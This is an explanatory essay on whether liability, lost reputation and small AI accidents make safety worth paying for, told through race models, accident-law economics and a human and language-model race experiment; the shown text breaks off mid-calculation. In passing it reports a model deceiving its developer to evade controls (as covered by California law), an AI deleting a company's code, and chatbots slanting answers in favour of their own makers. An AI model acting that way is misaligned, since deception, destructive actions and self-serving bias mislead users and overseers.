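# Do small AI accidents, public backlash and lost reputation make safety pay for AI developers?

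## The racing problem and the idea that small failures punish carelessness

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) compete to release more capable systems, and making those systems safer takes money and time. If a developer spends three more months on testing, a rival may reach the market first. Many researchers therefore describe AI development as a race in which competition reduces safety. In most other industries, firms have a reason to be careful because they know that selling a faulty product can lead to lost customers, damages or regulatory action. AI systems already fail often enough for similar pressure to exist. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) notes that the AI Incident Database, a public collection, holds more than 1,000 cases in which AI systems caused or nearly caused harm. It is less clear whether failures of this size cost developers enough to make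 caution profitable, and whether the resulting caution would also protect people from a much larger disaster.

### The race model

A race model is a formal model in which competitors gain by finishing a technology first and can trade safety for speed. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a short technical report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, presents the best-known one for AI.

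In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Safety slows a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. If it works, the winner receives 1 and every other team receives 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. If it causes a disaster, every team receives 0. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

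Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, and all have settled on the same s. One team now considers cutting its safety by a tiny amount ε. The cut raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning is worth s to the team and losing is worth (1 − e)s, so the difference is es, and the cut brings in esε/μ. On the other side of the ledger, the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases its AI is now slightly more likely to fail, which costs ε/n. Teams keep cutting until the two amounts are equal, and that happens at

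s = μ/(en),

or at full safety if this number comes out at 1 or more. With μ = 1 and two fully hostile teams, each chooses s = 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five such teams it is 80%.

Neither of the two hostile teams gets ahead in this result. Both cut safety by the same amount, so each still wins half the time, as it would if both took full precautions. Each team's expected payoff is 0.25, compared with 0.5 under full safety. But full safety is unstable because either team can gain by cutting its own. If one team keeps its safety at 1 while the other drops to 0.9, the less careful team's chance of winning rises from 50% to 59.5% and its payoff from 0.50 to about 0.54. The careful team's payoff falls to about 0.41, which gives it a reason to cut safety too.

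Armstrong and colleagues found that lower enmity always reduces the danger, that having fewer teams usually does, and that information increases it. If each of the two hostile teams learns its own capability before choosing, the chance of disaster rises from one half to two thirds, because a team that knows it is weak has more reason to gamble.

The model contains only one accident, which comes at the end and leaves everyone with zero, including the careless team and the bystanders. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) point out this assumption in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*. They suggest that it would fit a disaster after which governments banned the technology altogether, and that the model could also cover disasters from which society eventually recovers. As it stands, though, the model doesn't include failures that hurt the careless team more than its rivals, or failures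 that happen early enough for the team to change course. Later race models add the risk of a setback that only the unsafe developer suffers. But in an experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, players responded more to their rival's choices and their own position than to the size of that risk.

### Accidents that the developer pays for

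In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, then at OpenAI, gave an early account of how failures punish carelessness. They mostly worried about races, but they began with the ordinary economics of product safety. Customers who can tell safe products from unsafe ones pay less for the unsafe ones or stop buying them. Courts award damages, and regulators impose fines or stricter rules. A company that expects to deal with the same customers and regulators for years should consider all this before it releases anything. The three researchers also doubted that AI development has a finish line. If developers compete perpetually to stay ahead, they will make many releases, so there will be many occasions on which a failure can hurt them.

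Askell and colleagues used the same reasoning to explain why drug companies mostly do not race to the bottom on safety, even though they also gain a great deal from being first. They thought the most plausible reason was that regulation, liability and markets make drug companies bear more of the cost of their failures, which raises the "bottom" to a level the public can accept. They did not test this explanation. They also thought the same incentives were weaker in AI, where buyers can hardly judge how safe a complex model is and many of the people harmed are not customers. Six years later, Grey and Segerie still described approval requirements for most AI applications as minimal or nonexistent.

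Whether small failures punish carelessness depends on who bears the cost. The social loss from a failure is its cost to everyone, and the private loss is the part that falls on the developer. *Economic Analysis of Accident Law* (Shavell, 2002) uses a small example to show how differently the two can lead people to behave. An accident would cause a loss of 100. If the injurer takes no care, the chance of an accident is 15%, so the expected social loss is 15. Moderate care costs 3 and lowers the chance to 10%, for a total of 13 in care and expected accident losses. High care costs 6 but lowers the chance only to 8%, so the total rises to 14.

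Society does best with moderate care, because the highest level of care prevents more accidents but costs more than it saves. Someone who pays nothing for the accidents they cause will take no care, because care would only add to their expenses. Under strict liability, which makes injurers pay for all the losses they cause, the same person chooses moderate care out of self-interest.

A non-catastrophic accident is a harmful failure from which the developer and society can recover. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) lists a recent case in which an AI system accidentally deleted all of a company's code. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, because of luck or a late safeguard. Grey and Segerie describe one from OpenAI's work on GPT-2, an early language model. A reversed sign in the training reward taught the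 model to write fluent English that was as offensive as possible. This happened while the researchers slept, and they noticed when the training run had ended.

An incident is a non-catastrophic accident or a near miss that someone has noticed and recorded. Wei and Heim also count near misses as incidents, but the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, does not. Its *Name it to tame it* reserves "AI incident" for events with actual harm and calls an event that could plausibly lead to harm an "AI hazard". Laws also differ. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) notes that the European Union's AI Act ties its reporting duty to harm that has happened. California's SB 53 also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, even when nobody is hurt, if this materially raises catastrophic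 risk. These differences affect the incentive to be safe, because a developer that is allowed to keep a near miss to itself will rarely lose customers over it.

When the reactions of users, investors, courts or regulators make safety worth paying for, economists would call the payoff an endogenous reward because it arises within the economic model, without an outside subsidy. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) describes a provider that rents out a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it as a chatbot. If the chatbot gives customers bad legal advice about cancellations, the agency bears the loss of reputation or the penalty, and the provider does not. The provider still has a reason to make the model safer, because a safer model saves the agencies money and they will pay more for access to it.

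Competition among the agencies even tends to push their own safety spending above the level that would maximize the industry's profits, because lower accident costs help an agency take business from its rivals. In the race model, competition has the opposite effect. The provider, however, may spend too little on safety, because the fee gives it only part of what its safety work is worth to the others. Tsoy's model covers frequent, lower-impact errors and leaves out catastrophic risks.

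### When extra safety pays

The comparison that a developer has to make is simple to write down. Shavell (2008), in *Liability for Accidents*, writes x for spending on care, p(x) for the probability of an accident and h for the harm, and takes society's aim to be the smallest possible x + p(x)h. A developer that cares only about profit does the same sum with its private loss in place of h. An extra safety measure therefore pays when

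(p₀ − p₁) × L > C.

Here p₀ is the probability of an accident without the measure, p₁ is the probability with it, L is the private loss if an accident happens, and C is the full cost of the measure, including the value of lost speed.

Suppose a developer could delay a release by two months for more testing (the figures are invented). Staff and computing would cost $20 million, and the developer would lose another $30 million in business to rivals, so C is $50 million. The tests would lower the chance of a serious accident in the first year from 10% to 4%. If such an accident would cost the developer $1 billion in lost customers, damages and fines, the tests save it 0.06 × $1 billion, or $60 million, on average. Delaying the release therefore gains the developer $10 million on average, which gives it a reason to delay even without a subsidy or a moral motive.

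If the private loss is halved to $500 million, the expected saving drops to $30 million and the developer releases the system without the tests, even though the system is no safer than before and an accident would do just as much damage. If the social loss is $2 billion, the tests are worth $120 million to society in both cases. The developer runs them only if its private loss would exceed about $833 million, regardless of what they are worth to society.

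Racing raises C, the other side of the inequality. Suppose a close rival doubles the value of the lost time to $60 million. C is then $80 million, and even the prospect of a $1 billion loss no longer justifies the delay. The risk of an accident that would keep a developer with a comfortable lead careful may therefore fail to slow one with a close rival.

A firm's private loss can easily fall by half. If victims can trace only half of all accidents to the firm that caused them, its expected liability is half the harm. Shavell's remedy is to raise damages so that a firm that pays with probability q owes 1/q times the harm. This fails once damages exceed the firm's assets, because further harm then costs it nothing, which lawyers and economists call the judgment-proof problem. The test also assumes that developers know roughly what p₀ and p₁ are. Askell and colleagues thought this doubtful for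 neural networks, whose failures are hard to predict, and an overconfident developer will underestimate what its safety work would save. But they also regarded a purely profit-driven company as a kind of worst case, since the people who run and staff AI companies often care about preventing harm for its own sake.

### What has to happen for small failures to prevent large ones

A developer can pass this test for chatbot errors and still be heading for a catastrophe. Small failures protect against a catastrophe only if five things happen.

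1. A failure occurs before the catastrophe does. Some risks may have no smaller precursor at all.

2. Someone sees it. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for recording near misses in AI, though mature high-risk industries collect them as a matter of routine. They also cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, and not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents.

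3. People blame the right developer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to their source. Supply chains add to the difficulty: Tsoy assumes that the provider of a model escapes direct blame because it does not fully control how other firms train and use it.

4. The failure costs that developer enough to outweigh the cost of safety. Often much of the cost lands on third parties. When someone uses an AI system to make sexual images of a person without consent, the victim bears a cost that never appears in the developer's accounts.

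5. The developer responds by reducing the dangerous risk, and not only the visible one.

The last condition is easy to overlook, because a developer may react quickly and sincerely and still not meet it. A company whose chatbot has insulted customers can train it to be polite. The embarrassment stops and sales recover, but the chance that a later system does something disastrous may not change. There is some indirect evidence that attention drifts toward the smaller problems. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) discusses a survey of machine learning experts in which 70% wanted society to give safety research more or much more priority. When the question's examples of safety research included work on frequent, less serious problems such as biased decisions, the overall share did not change, but fewer experts chose "much more". The paper takes this as a sign that catastrophic risks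 are especially neglected. That is a lot to infer from the wording of one question, and the survey covered experts' views on research priorities, not company spending.

Askell and colleagues recognized limits to how well markets and courts can punish carelessness. Courts can hold a company liable only if the accident is not catastrophic and the legal system can still enforce its judgments. If AI progress came in a sudden leap, a developer could also gain an enormous advantage before any customer could react. In that case, they expected measures taken beforehand, such as industry self-regulation or international oversight, to work better than markets and courts that respond afterwards.

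## Race models in which an unsafe developer can suffer a setback

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race in which, unlike in Armstrong and colleagues' model, carelessness can ruin the careless developer but spare its rival. The paper calls this a personal setback. It does not specify what a setback consists of, but a wave of lawsuits, a mass departure of customers or a government order to stop work would all fit. The setback risk is the probability that an unsafe developer loses its gains this way. The model can be used to calculate how high that risk must be before a developer with a close rival does better by being careful.

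### How the race works

Two developers compete to reach what Han and colleagues call AI supremacy in some market. Getting there takes W steps. In each round, each developer chooses between safe development, which costs c and moves it forward one step, and unsafe development, which costs nothing and moves it forward s steps, where s is greater than 1. A developer that always chooses unsafe development therefore finishes in W/s rounds instead of W. The first to finish receives a prize B, and developers that finish together split it. Each round they also sell intermediate products in a market worth b, which they share in proportion to their speed.

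Unsafe development carries two risks. In each round, someone finds out about it with probability p_fo. Customers then stay away and the developer earns nothing from that round's product, though it keeps its progress in the race. The second risk is a much harsher setback that destroys everything the developer has earned, including the prize. A developer that always cuts corners suffers this setback with probability p_r, and one that cuts corners in half of its rounds suffers it with probability p_r/2.

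Han and colleagues mostly use b = 4, c = 1 and s = 1.5. With these values and no detection, two safe developers earn 1 each per round and two unsafe ones earn 2 each. If only one developer cuts corners, it earns 2.4 and the safe one earns 0.6. Within a single round, a developer therefore earns more by cutting corners, whatever its rival does, and the two risks are the only reasons not to.

A developer follows one of three strategies: always safe, always unsafe, or conditionally safe, which means starting safe and then copying the rival's previous move. Han and colleagues model a population of 100 developers who meet in pairs and tend to imitate those who earn more, rather than working out the best strategy. Safe play is "selected" over unsafe play if one safe developer is more likely to convert an unsafe population than one unsafe developer is to convert a safe population. In a large population,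 the selected strategy is the one that earns more in total when its earnings against a safe rival and against an unsafe rival are added together. A developer would prefer the same strategy if it thought its rival equally likely to be safe or unsafe.

### Two thresholds in a short race

Suppose the race is short, so that the prize is far larger than anything the developers can earn from products on the way. The terms with b and c then hardly matter. The model compares developers by their average income per round, and an unsafe developer collects its prize in fewer rounds, so the prize counts for s times as much. That leaves four payoffs:

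- Two safe developers receive B/(2W) each.
- Two unsafe developers receive (1 − p_r) × sB/(2W) each.
- An unsafe developer with a safe rival receives (1 − p_r) × sB/W.
- A safe developer with an unsafe rival receives almost nothing.

Developers as a group do better if all are safe than if all are unsafe when B/(2W) > (1 − p_r) × sB/(2W). Most of this cancels, and the condition becomes

p_r > 1 − 1/s.

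Call this the collective threshold. To find out when imitation leads developers to safe play, add up each strategy's two payoffs. Safe play is selected when B/(2W) > (1 − p_r) × (sB/W + sB/(2W)). The bracket on the right comes to 3sB/(2W), so the condition is

p_r > 1 − 1/(3s).

This selection threshold is always higher than the collective threshold. An unsafe developer wins the whole prize against a safe rival and half of it against an unsafe one, while a safe developer wins half against a safe rival and nothing against an unsafe one. At s = 1.5, the collective threshold is about 0.33 and the selection threshold is about 0.78.

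Han and colleagues call the range between them the dilemma zone. With a prize of 10,000, a race of 100 rounds and a setback risk of 0.6, two safe developers receive 50 each per round, and two unsafe ones receive 30 each. But a developer that cuts corners against a safe rival expects 60 and leaves the rival with nothing, so both end up unsafe and each is 20 per round worse off. If the setback risk rises to 0.7, cutting corners against a safe rival brings in 45, which is less than the 50 from staying safe, so two safe developers have no reason to change. Safe play still loses out to unsafe play in the population, because a safe developer that meets an unsafe one gets nothing, while two unsafe developers get 22.5 each. Above 0.78, the setback is likely enough for safe play to spread without outside help.

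Below 0.33, unsafe development gives developers higher payoffs and spreads. Han and colleagues call this the innovation zone and warn that safety rules there would reduce social welfare. They measure welfare by the developers' average payoff, which excludes harm to users and bystanders. A developer could therefore fall in the innovation zone even if its failures harmed outsiders ten times as much as they harmed the developer.

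More competitors make the problem worse, because the selection threshold rises with the number of developers while the collective threshold stays the same. With five developers and s = 1.5, the selection threshold reaches 0.94, since a larger group is more likely to include at least one developer that cuts corners and wins. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020) placed developers on networks in which each one competes only with its neighbours. A regular grid made almost no difference, but unsafe play fell markedly when a few developers had many rivals and most had only a few. Cimpeanu and colleagues suggest that regulators could concentrate on an influential minority. However, the leading AI companies nearly all compete with one another, which is closer to the original model.

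### Setbacks that destroy only part of the payoff

A setback in this model wipes the developer out, and few of the failures that AI companies have lived through did anything of the kind. Han and colleagues do not consider smaller losses, but their model extends to them easily. Suppose a setback destroys a fraction k of the developer's payoff. The developer keeps everything with probability 1 − p_r and keeps the fraction 1 − k with probability p_r. On average it keeps

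(1 − p_r) + p_r(1 − k) = 1 − k × p_r.

This expression takes the place of 1 − p_r in every payoff, so both thresholds now apply to the product k × p_r, the share of its payoff that an unsafe developer expects to lose. Safe play is selected when

k × p_r > 1 − 1/(3s).

At s = 1.5, a setback that removes less than 78% of the payoff cannot select safe play, even if it is certain to happen. A certain loss of half the payoff leaves developers in the dilemma zone, where they would all be better off playing safe but still cut corners. If the certain loss is below a third, they have no common interest in safety.

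The table gives the share of its payoff that an unsafe developer must expect to lose, for different speed advantages.

| Speed advantage (s) | For all-safe to beat all-unsafe | For safe play to be selected, two developers | For safe play to be selected, five developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 9% | 70% | 92% |
| 1.5 | 33% | 78% | 94% |
| 2 | 50% | 83% | 96% |
| 3 | 67% | 89% | 97% |

Even when skipping safety makes a developer only 10% faster, it takes an expected loss of 70% from setbacks to make safety the better choice, because the slightest lead wins the entire prize. A smaller speed advantage helps developers who can agree among themselves to be safe, but does little for those who cannot.

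The effect of an accident also depends on what makes up the developer's payoff. In the example with a prize of 10,000 and 100 rounds, an unsafe developer with a safe rival finishes in about 67 rounds and sells products worth about 160 along the way. Losing all those sales to an accident would reduce its payoff by only 1.6%. Bad publicity and refunds are therefore almost irrelevant in a short race. An accident matters much only if it reduces the developer's chance of winning or the value of what it wins.

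The model may understate the reward for safety because it assumes that when an unsafe developer suffers a setback, nobody collects the prize and the careful rival gets almost nothing. In a real market, the rival would often continue and finish. If the prize went to whichever developer remained in the race, and setbacks struck the two independently, the selection threshold at s = 1.5 would fall from 0.78 to about 0.59. That is still high, but it suggests that a careful developer may benefit most from still being in business when a careless one fails.

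### Why detection matters more in a long race

In a long race, the prize is so distant that income from products matters more. Han and colleagues model this with a million rounds, so the same prize of 10,000 is worth only 0.01 per round, while the market is worth 4 per round. The effect of speed on the prize then stops mattering, and the outcome depends on how often people find out about unsafe work.

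Suppose p_fo, the chance that unsafe work comes to light in a given round, is 0.5. A safe developer earns 1 per round against a safe rival and 1.8 against an unsafe one, because it takes the whole market whenever the unsafe rival's customers stay away. An unsafe developer earns 1.2 against a safe rival and 1.5 against an unsafe one. The safe developer's total of 2.8 exceeds the unsafe developer's 2.7, so safe play is selected even if the setback risk is zero. Without detection, the setback risk would have to exceed 0.64 for "always safe" to prevail over "always unsafe".

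The same detection rate has no effect in a short race, because the developer loses one round of sales with each discovery but keeps its progress. Han and colleagues also tested a longer punishment, in which customers stay away for several rounds after a discovery. This changed nothing in the short race, but in the long race it had the same effect as detecting unsafe work every time.

Conditional safety also does better in a long race. A conditionally safe developer loses a little to an unsafe rival in the first round and then copies its behavior, while two conditionally safe developers never start cutting corners. With no detection, this strategy spreads once the setback risk passes 0.25, although developers as a group would earn more from cutting corners until the risk reaches 0.5. Han and colleagues conclude that governments should encourage risk-taking between these two values. That advice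 again rests on a measure of welfare that counts only developers.

Whether small failures can discipline AI companies depends heavily on which kind of race the companies think they are in. Askell and colleagues, who doubted that AI development has a finish line, described something close to the long race, in which lost sales hurt. A company that expects to reach a decisive lead within a few years is in the short race. Han and colleagues mention, but do not model, the possibility that discoveries of unsafe work lengthen the race, for instance because people lose trust in AI. An accident could then move a short race towards the conditions in which detection works, although it would delay careful developers as well as careless ones.

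### How people played the race

Fernández Domingos and Han turned the model into an online game to test whether people respond to setback risk as the theory predicts. They recruited 471 participants through Prolific, a platform for paid research volunteers. Of these, 340 completed the game, and the main analysis included 338.

Each participant played a technology company with one competitor. In every round, each player chose Safe, which moved them one step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps. The per-round payoffs were the same as in the example above (1, 0.6, 2.4 or 2). The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each round, which gives nine rounds on average. The player with the most steps won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players shared the prize.

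The setback came at the end of the game and could affect only a player who had won or tied. It took away everything that player had earned. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. A player who had chosen Unsafe every time faced the maximum, and a player who had chosen it half the time faced half of that.

Two players who always chose Safe could expect 59 units each. If both always chose Unsafe, they could expect about 61 units each at a maximum risk of 10%, about 27 at 60%, and just under 7 at 90%. Despite these large differences, the average share of Unsafe choices was 64.0% in the 10% group, 55.8% in the 60% group and 56.4% in the 90% group. The researchers had predicted in advance that players would be safer at 90% than at 60%, but they found no detectable difference.

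The researchers added the 10% group after the first results had come in. Its higher rate of Unsafe choices was barely statistically significant in a simple comparison, and not significant in a regression that controlled for age, sex, nationality and risk attitude. The groups differed in nationality, with 67 of the 97 players in the 10% group coming from South Africa, compared with 24 of 105 in the 60% group. Before the race, players had chosen among gambles that ranged from a sure payment to a very risky bet. Those choices did not predict how often they played Unsafe, so a taste for risk does not seem to explain the results.

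The rival's last choice was a better predictor of a player's choice. The odds that a player chose Unsafe roughly doubled after the rival chose it. Players who began with Unsafe also tended to keep choosing it.

The evidence is weaker for the effect in the paper's title, that falling behind drives unsafe development. When both players had just chosen Safe, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about a third higher for each step they trailed. This result was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. When a player had just chosen Unsafe, the estimated odds were slightly lower for each step they trailed. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for all these patterns only after their original predictions had failed, and they caution against reading them as cause and effect.

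The rules may also have encouraged trailing players to choose Unsafe. Only winners could suffer a setback, so Unsafe carried no such risk for a player who was behind unless that player caught up and won. A real company in second place can also be sued or lose customers. And because the setback came after the last decision, no player made another choice after suffering one. The results show that a known future risk did little to slow people down, but they don't show how people would react to a small accident in the middle of a race.

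### How language models played it

In August 2026 a larger team that included both researchers repeated the race with language models as the players. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) compared 340 human records with 60 from each of seven models, most of them small and inexpensive. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time. The models' rates ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, with Claude Sonnet 5 at 22% and Claude Opus 5 at 33%.

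Some models reacted to setback risk much more than people did. Gemini-3-Flash chose Unsafe every time when the maximum risk was 10%, 72% of the time at 60%, and 54% at 90%. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe on nearly every decision at low risk and Safe on nearly every decision at high risk. This pattern comes close to what would serve both players best, because two players who always choose Safe earn more than two who always choose Unsafe once the maximum risk exceeds about 13%. GPT-5-nano hardly reacted to the risk, choosing Unsafe between 12% and 15% of the time.

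The models were also far more uniform than people. Pham and colleagues compared all the records with eleven common patterns of play and found every pattern among the human players. All of Claude Opus 5's records fitted one of two patterns. GPT-5.4-nano came very close to the human average, at 54%, but more than half of its records fitted none of the eleven. The rival's last move was by far the best predictor of a person's next choice. Among the models, this was clearly true only of Claude Sonnet 5. For GPT-5-nano, the best predictor was the gap between the players.

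When the researchers' instructions described the company's executive as willing to take risks instead of cautious, the share of Unsafe choices rose by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. People's measured attitude to risk had almost no connection with how they played.

It is unclear how well the seven models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested comprehension in detail only on a different, smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but correctly worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22% of the time and expected payoffs only 17% of the time. The seven models' choices are therefore weak evidence of how an AI system would weigh risks for a real company. They show, however, that the same setback risk can deter one decision-maker almost entirely and have no effect on another. The thresholds in Han and colleagues'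 model cannot capture this difference.

### When the only penalty is a disaster that everyone shares

In other recent models of the AI race, disaster again strikes all developers together. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a 2025 paper on the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), the possible catastrophe appears in every competitor's payoff and cancels out when each decides how soon to deploy its system. A worse catastrophe therefore doesn't deter any of them from deploying early.

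Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, modelled firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while safety lowers the risk of "doom" but slows the firm down. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes into speed and the risk rises. Beyond a critical market size, firms keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explained in a UChicago Harris article (2026) that doom would hit a firm whether or not it took part, "so they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

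A small example with invented figures shows how joining a race can be rational. Suppose each firm would lose 100 if doom occurred, and the other firms already create a 20% chance of it. A firm that stays out expects to lose 20. If it joins, it raises the risk by one percentage point, which adds 1 to its expected loss, but it also gains a chance of winning worth 5, so it expects to lose 16. The firm expects a loss either way, but a smaller one if it races. This calculation does not include the firm's share of the blame.

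Small accidents would matter in this model only if a firm that skimped on safety lost resources or fell behind its rivals before anyone reached AGI. A fine would not necessarily make firms more careful. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that giving each firm more resources always speeds up the race but makes it safer in some markets and more dangerous in others. By the same logic, a firm that loses money to an accident may cut its safety work as well as its speed. Falling behind a careful rival would be a more direct penalty.

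Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, are more hopeful about races in which a disaster would hurt every firm. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for "pacing the frontier", or slowing AI development so that safety research and institutions can catch up. Fudenberg and Koh then asked when two firms that care only about profit would slow down without government intervention.

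In this model, two firms can change speed at any moment, from a complete pause to a maximum. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate, slower than the firms' top speed. There is no danger as long as the more advanced firm stays at or below the level that safety knowledge can handle. Above that level, there is at every moment some chance of a disaster that ends both firms' profits for good, and that chance does not shrink as the firm moves further above it. A firm's profit rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's, but if both advance equally, both earn more.

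The trade-off is simplest when the danger is the same however far development goes beyond the safe level. Suppose the profits of two equal firms grow by 20% a year if both race, and safety advances at half the maximum speed of development. If both firms develop only as fast as safety advances, their profits grow by 10% a year. They lose ten percentage points of growth but avoid the risk of disaster, so both are better off if racing would carry an annual disaster rate above about 10%.

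Firms may race even when they share an interest in pacing. Fudenberg and Koh found that firms race when the danger is low and that pacing is the only stable outcome when it is high. In between, both outcomes are stable, and a firm that expects its rival to race will race too. High danger can stop the race because the risk depends on the leading firm. If that firm pauses, safety starts to catch up at once, and the firm keeps earning while its rival closes the gap. Pacing becomes harder if firms can temporarily hide new capabilities, because a firm could then build a lead before its rival noticed.

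In this model, a firm can't lose more than its rival by being more careless, because a disaster ends both firms' profits and neither can spend money on safety. A small accident that cut only the leader's profits would give the leader its own reason to slow down. But accidents could also encourage pacing even if customers and courts never found out who was to blame. Fudenberg and Koh assume that firms know how great the danger is. If firms were unsure, a small accident might convince them that the danger was greater than they had thought, which could move them from racing to pacing. Researchers could also learn something from an accident that made safety advance faster, which favours pacing in the model.

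*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much of the racing comes from the contest for first place and how much from the fact that each lab bears only part of the danger it creates. In an illustrative scenario, three labs race through the most dangerous period of development in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule on how much computing power they put into making AI more capable, they would take 69 months and the chance would be about 4%. Removing the contest first closes more than 90% of that gap. The figure depends on which cause is removed first, and averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for 65% of the gap. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, the average drops to 44%.

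Gan bases these numbers on assumptions about a hypothetical future and does not present them as estimates of the real risk. They agree in direction with Han and colleagues' results for a short race. Gan leaves customers out of the labs' payoffs, so an accident that only drove customers away would have no effect in this model. An accident that reduced a careless lab's chance of coming first would weaken its main reason to hurry.

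## Losing users: how reputation can reward safety

In a long race, a developer depends on income from its products, so it has much to lose if users leave. Economists have long argued that the prospect of losing customers can keep a seller honest. The argument works best for products that buyers can judge by using them. Few users can judge an AI system's safety that way, so they depend on journalists and other observers to tell them which developers are careful.

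### What a good name is worth

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, asked why a seller would deliver the quality it promised if no court enforced the promise. Buyers pay before they can inspect the product, so a seller who quietly lowers quality saves money straight away. But buyers notice when they use the product, and then stop buying from that seller. The seller stays honest if future profits from its good name are worth more than the one-time saving.

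This requires a price above cost, because a seller that only breaks even has no future profit to lose. Shapiro (1983), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations*, calculated how large the profit must be. Let m be the yearly profit from serving one customer honestly, g the saving from a year of low quality, and r the interest rate. The future profits from keeping the customer are worth m/r today, so honesty pays when m/r > g, or

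m > rg.

Shapiro argued that undercutting by competitors doesn't eliminate the profit from such a price, because a new seller has to sell at a loss until buyers learn how good its product is, and the later profit only repays that loss.

Suppose safety work costs a chatbot company $30 per subscriber per year and the interest rate is 10% (the figures are invented). If subscribers would notice within a year that the company had stopped this work, and would leave, a yearly profit of just over $3 per subscriber is enough to keep the company careful. That is small compared with the $240 a year that a $20-a-month subscription brings in.

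The result depends on subscribers noticing. Economists call a product a credence good if buyers cannot judge its quality even after using it, as with many car repairs. A chatbot user will notice a wrong train time, but not a skipped test of whether the model would help someone build a biological weapon. Let d be the chance that a customer finds out in a given year and leaves. The company then collects the saving year after year until that happens, and the condition becomes

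m > rg/d.

If d is 2%, the company needs a yearly profit of $150 per subscriber before safety pays, fifty times as much as before.

Customers who do see an accident may still not know whether carelessness or bad luck caused it. In the earlier example, testing lowers a developer's chance of a serious accident from 10% to 4%. If the same chances apply every year and customers leave after any accident, the careful developer sometimes loses them too, which makes its good name less valuable. The profit needed is then $30 × (0.10 + 0.04)/(0.10 − 0.04), or $70 per subscriber per year. Customers who could tell a careful developer's accident from a careless one's would give a stronger incentive, but they rarely have the information to do so.

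### When users rely on the media

In May 2024, Google's search engine suggested putting glue in pizza sauce to stop the cheese from sliding off. A post about the answer spread on social media, news outlets picked up the story, and Google adjusted the feature. *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) starts from this episode and uses a model to test whether media coverage could make developers careful without government rules.

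In the model, users and developers meet at random. A safe product costs its developer c_c more than an unsafe one, and the developer gains b_c whenever a user adopts its product, safe or not. The user gains b_u from a safe product and loses a larger amount, c_u, from an unsafe one, but cannot tell which is which. Some users always adopt, some never do, and the rest follow one of two media outlets. The careful outlet investigates developers, judges them correctly with probability q, and costs its readers c_i. The careless outlet is free, but its recommendations are no better than chance. Users and developers tend to switch to strategies that earn more.

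Users who always adopt, never adopt or follow the careless outlet treat safe and unsafe developers the same, so a developer gains nothing from being safe with them. Readers of the careful outlet adopt a safe product with probability q and an unsafe one with probability 1 − q. Safety therefore raises the chance of a sale to these readers by 2q − 1. If they make up a share f of all users, safety brings in f(2q − 1)b_c on average and costs c_c. It pays when

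f > c_c / ((2q − 1)b_c).

With q = 0.9, b_c = 4 and c_c = 1, the right-hand side is 1/3.2, or about 31%. The main simulations use values of b_c and c_c a tenth as large, which give the same share. More than two thirds of users can ignore the news and still get safe products, because the minority who follow it make carelessness less profitable than safety.

The required share rises quickly as the information gets worse. At q = 0.7 it is 62.5%, and below q = 0.625 safety does not pay even if every user follows the careful outlet. The incentive to be safe depends on how much more often the outlet recommends safe developers than unsafe ones, so an outlet that recommended every developer would give none of them a reason to be safe, even though it would be right about all the safe ones.

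Many people now get their information from AI developers' own products. *Corporate Loyalty* (2026) found strong evidence that models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI discuss their own makers' controversies more favourably than those of other companies, but no such evidence for models from Alibaba, Meta and Google. In one example, a model advised a user not to boycott OpenAI or materially reduce their use of its products. Someone who asks a chatbot whether to trust its developer may therefore get an answer that makes safe and unsafe developers look more alike.

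### Why users stop paying attention

Safety also depends on people reading, and they have less reason to read when products are safe. Take b_u = 4, c_u = 8 and c_i = 0.5, which are again ten times the values in some of the simulations, and let y be the share of developers who are safe. On average, a user who always adopts earns 12y − 8, a reader of the careful outlet earns 4.4y − 1.3, and a user who never adopts earns nothing.

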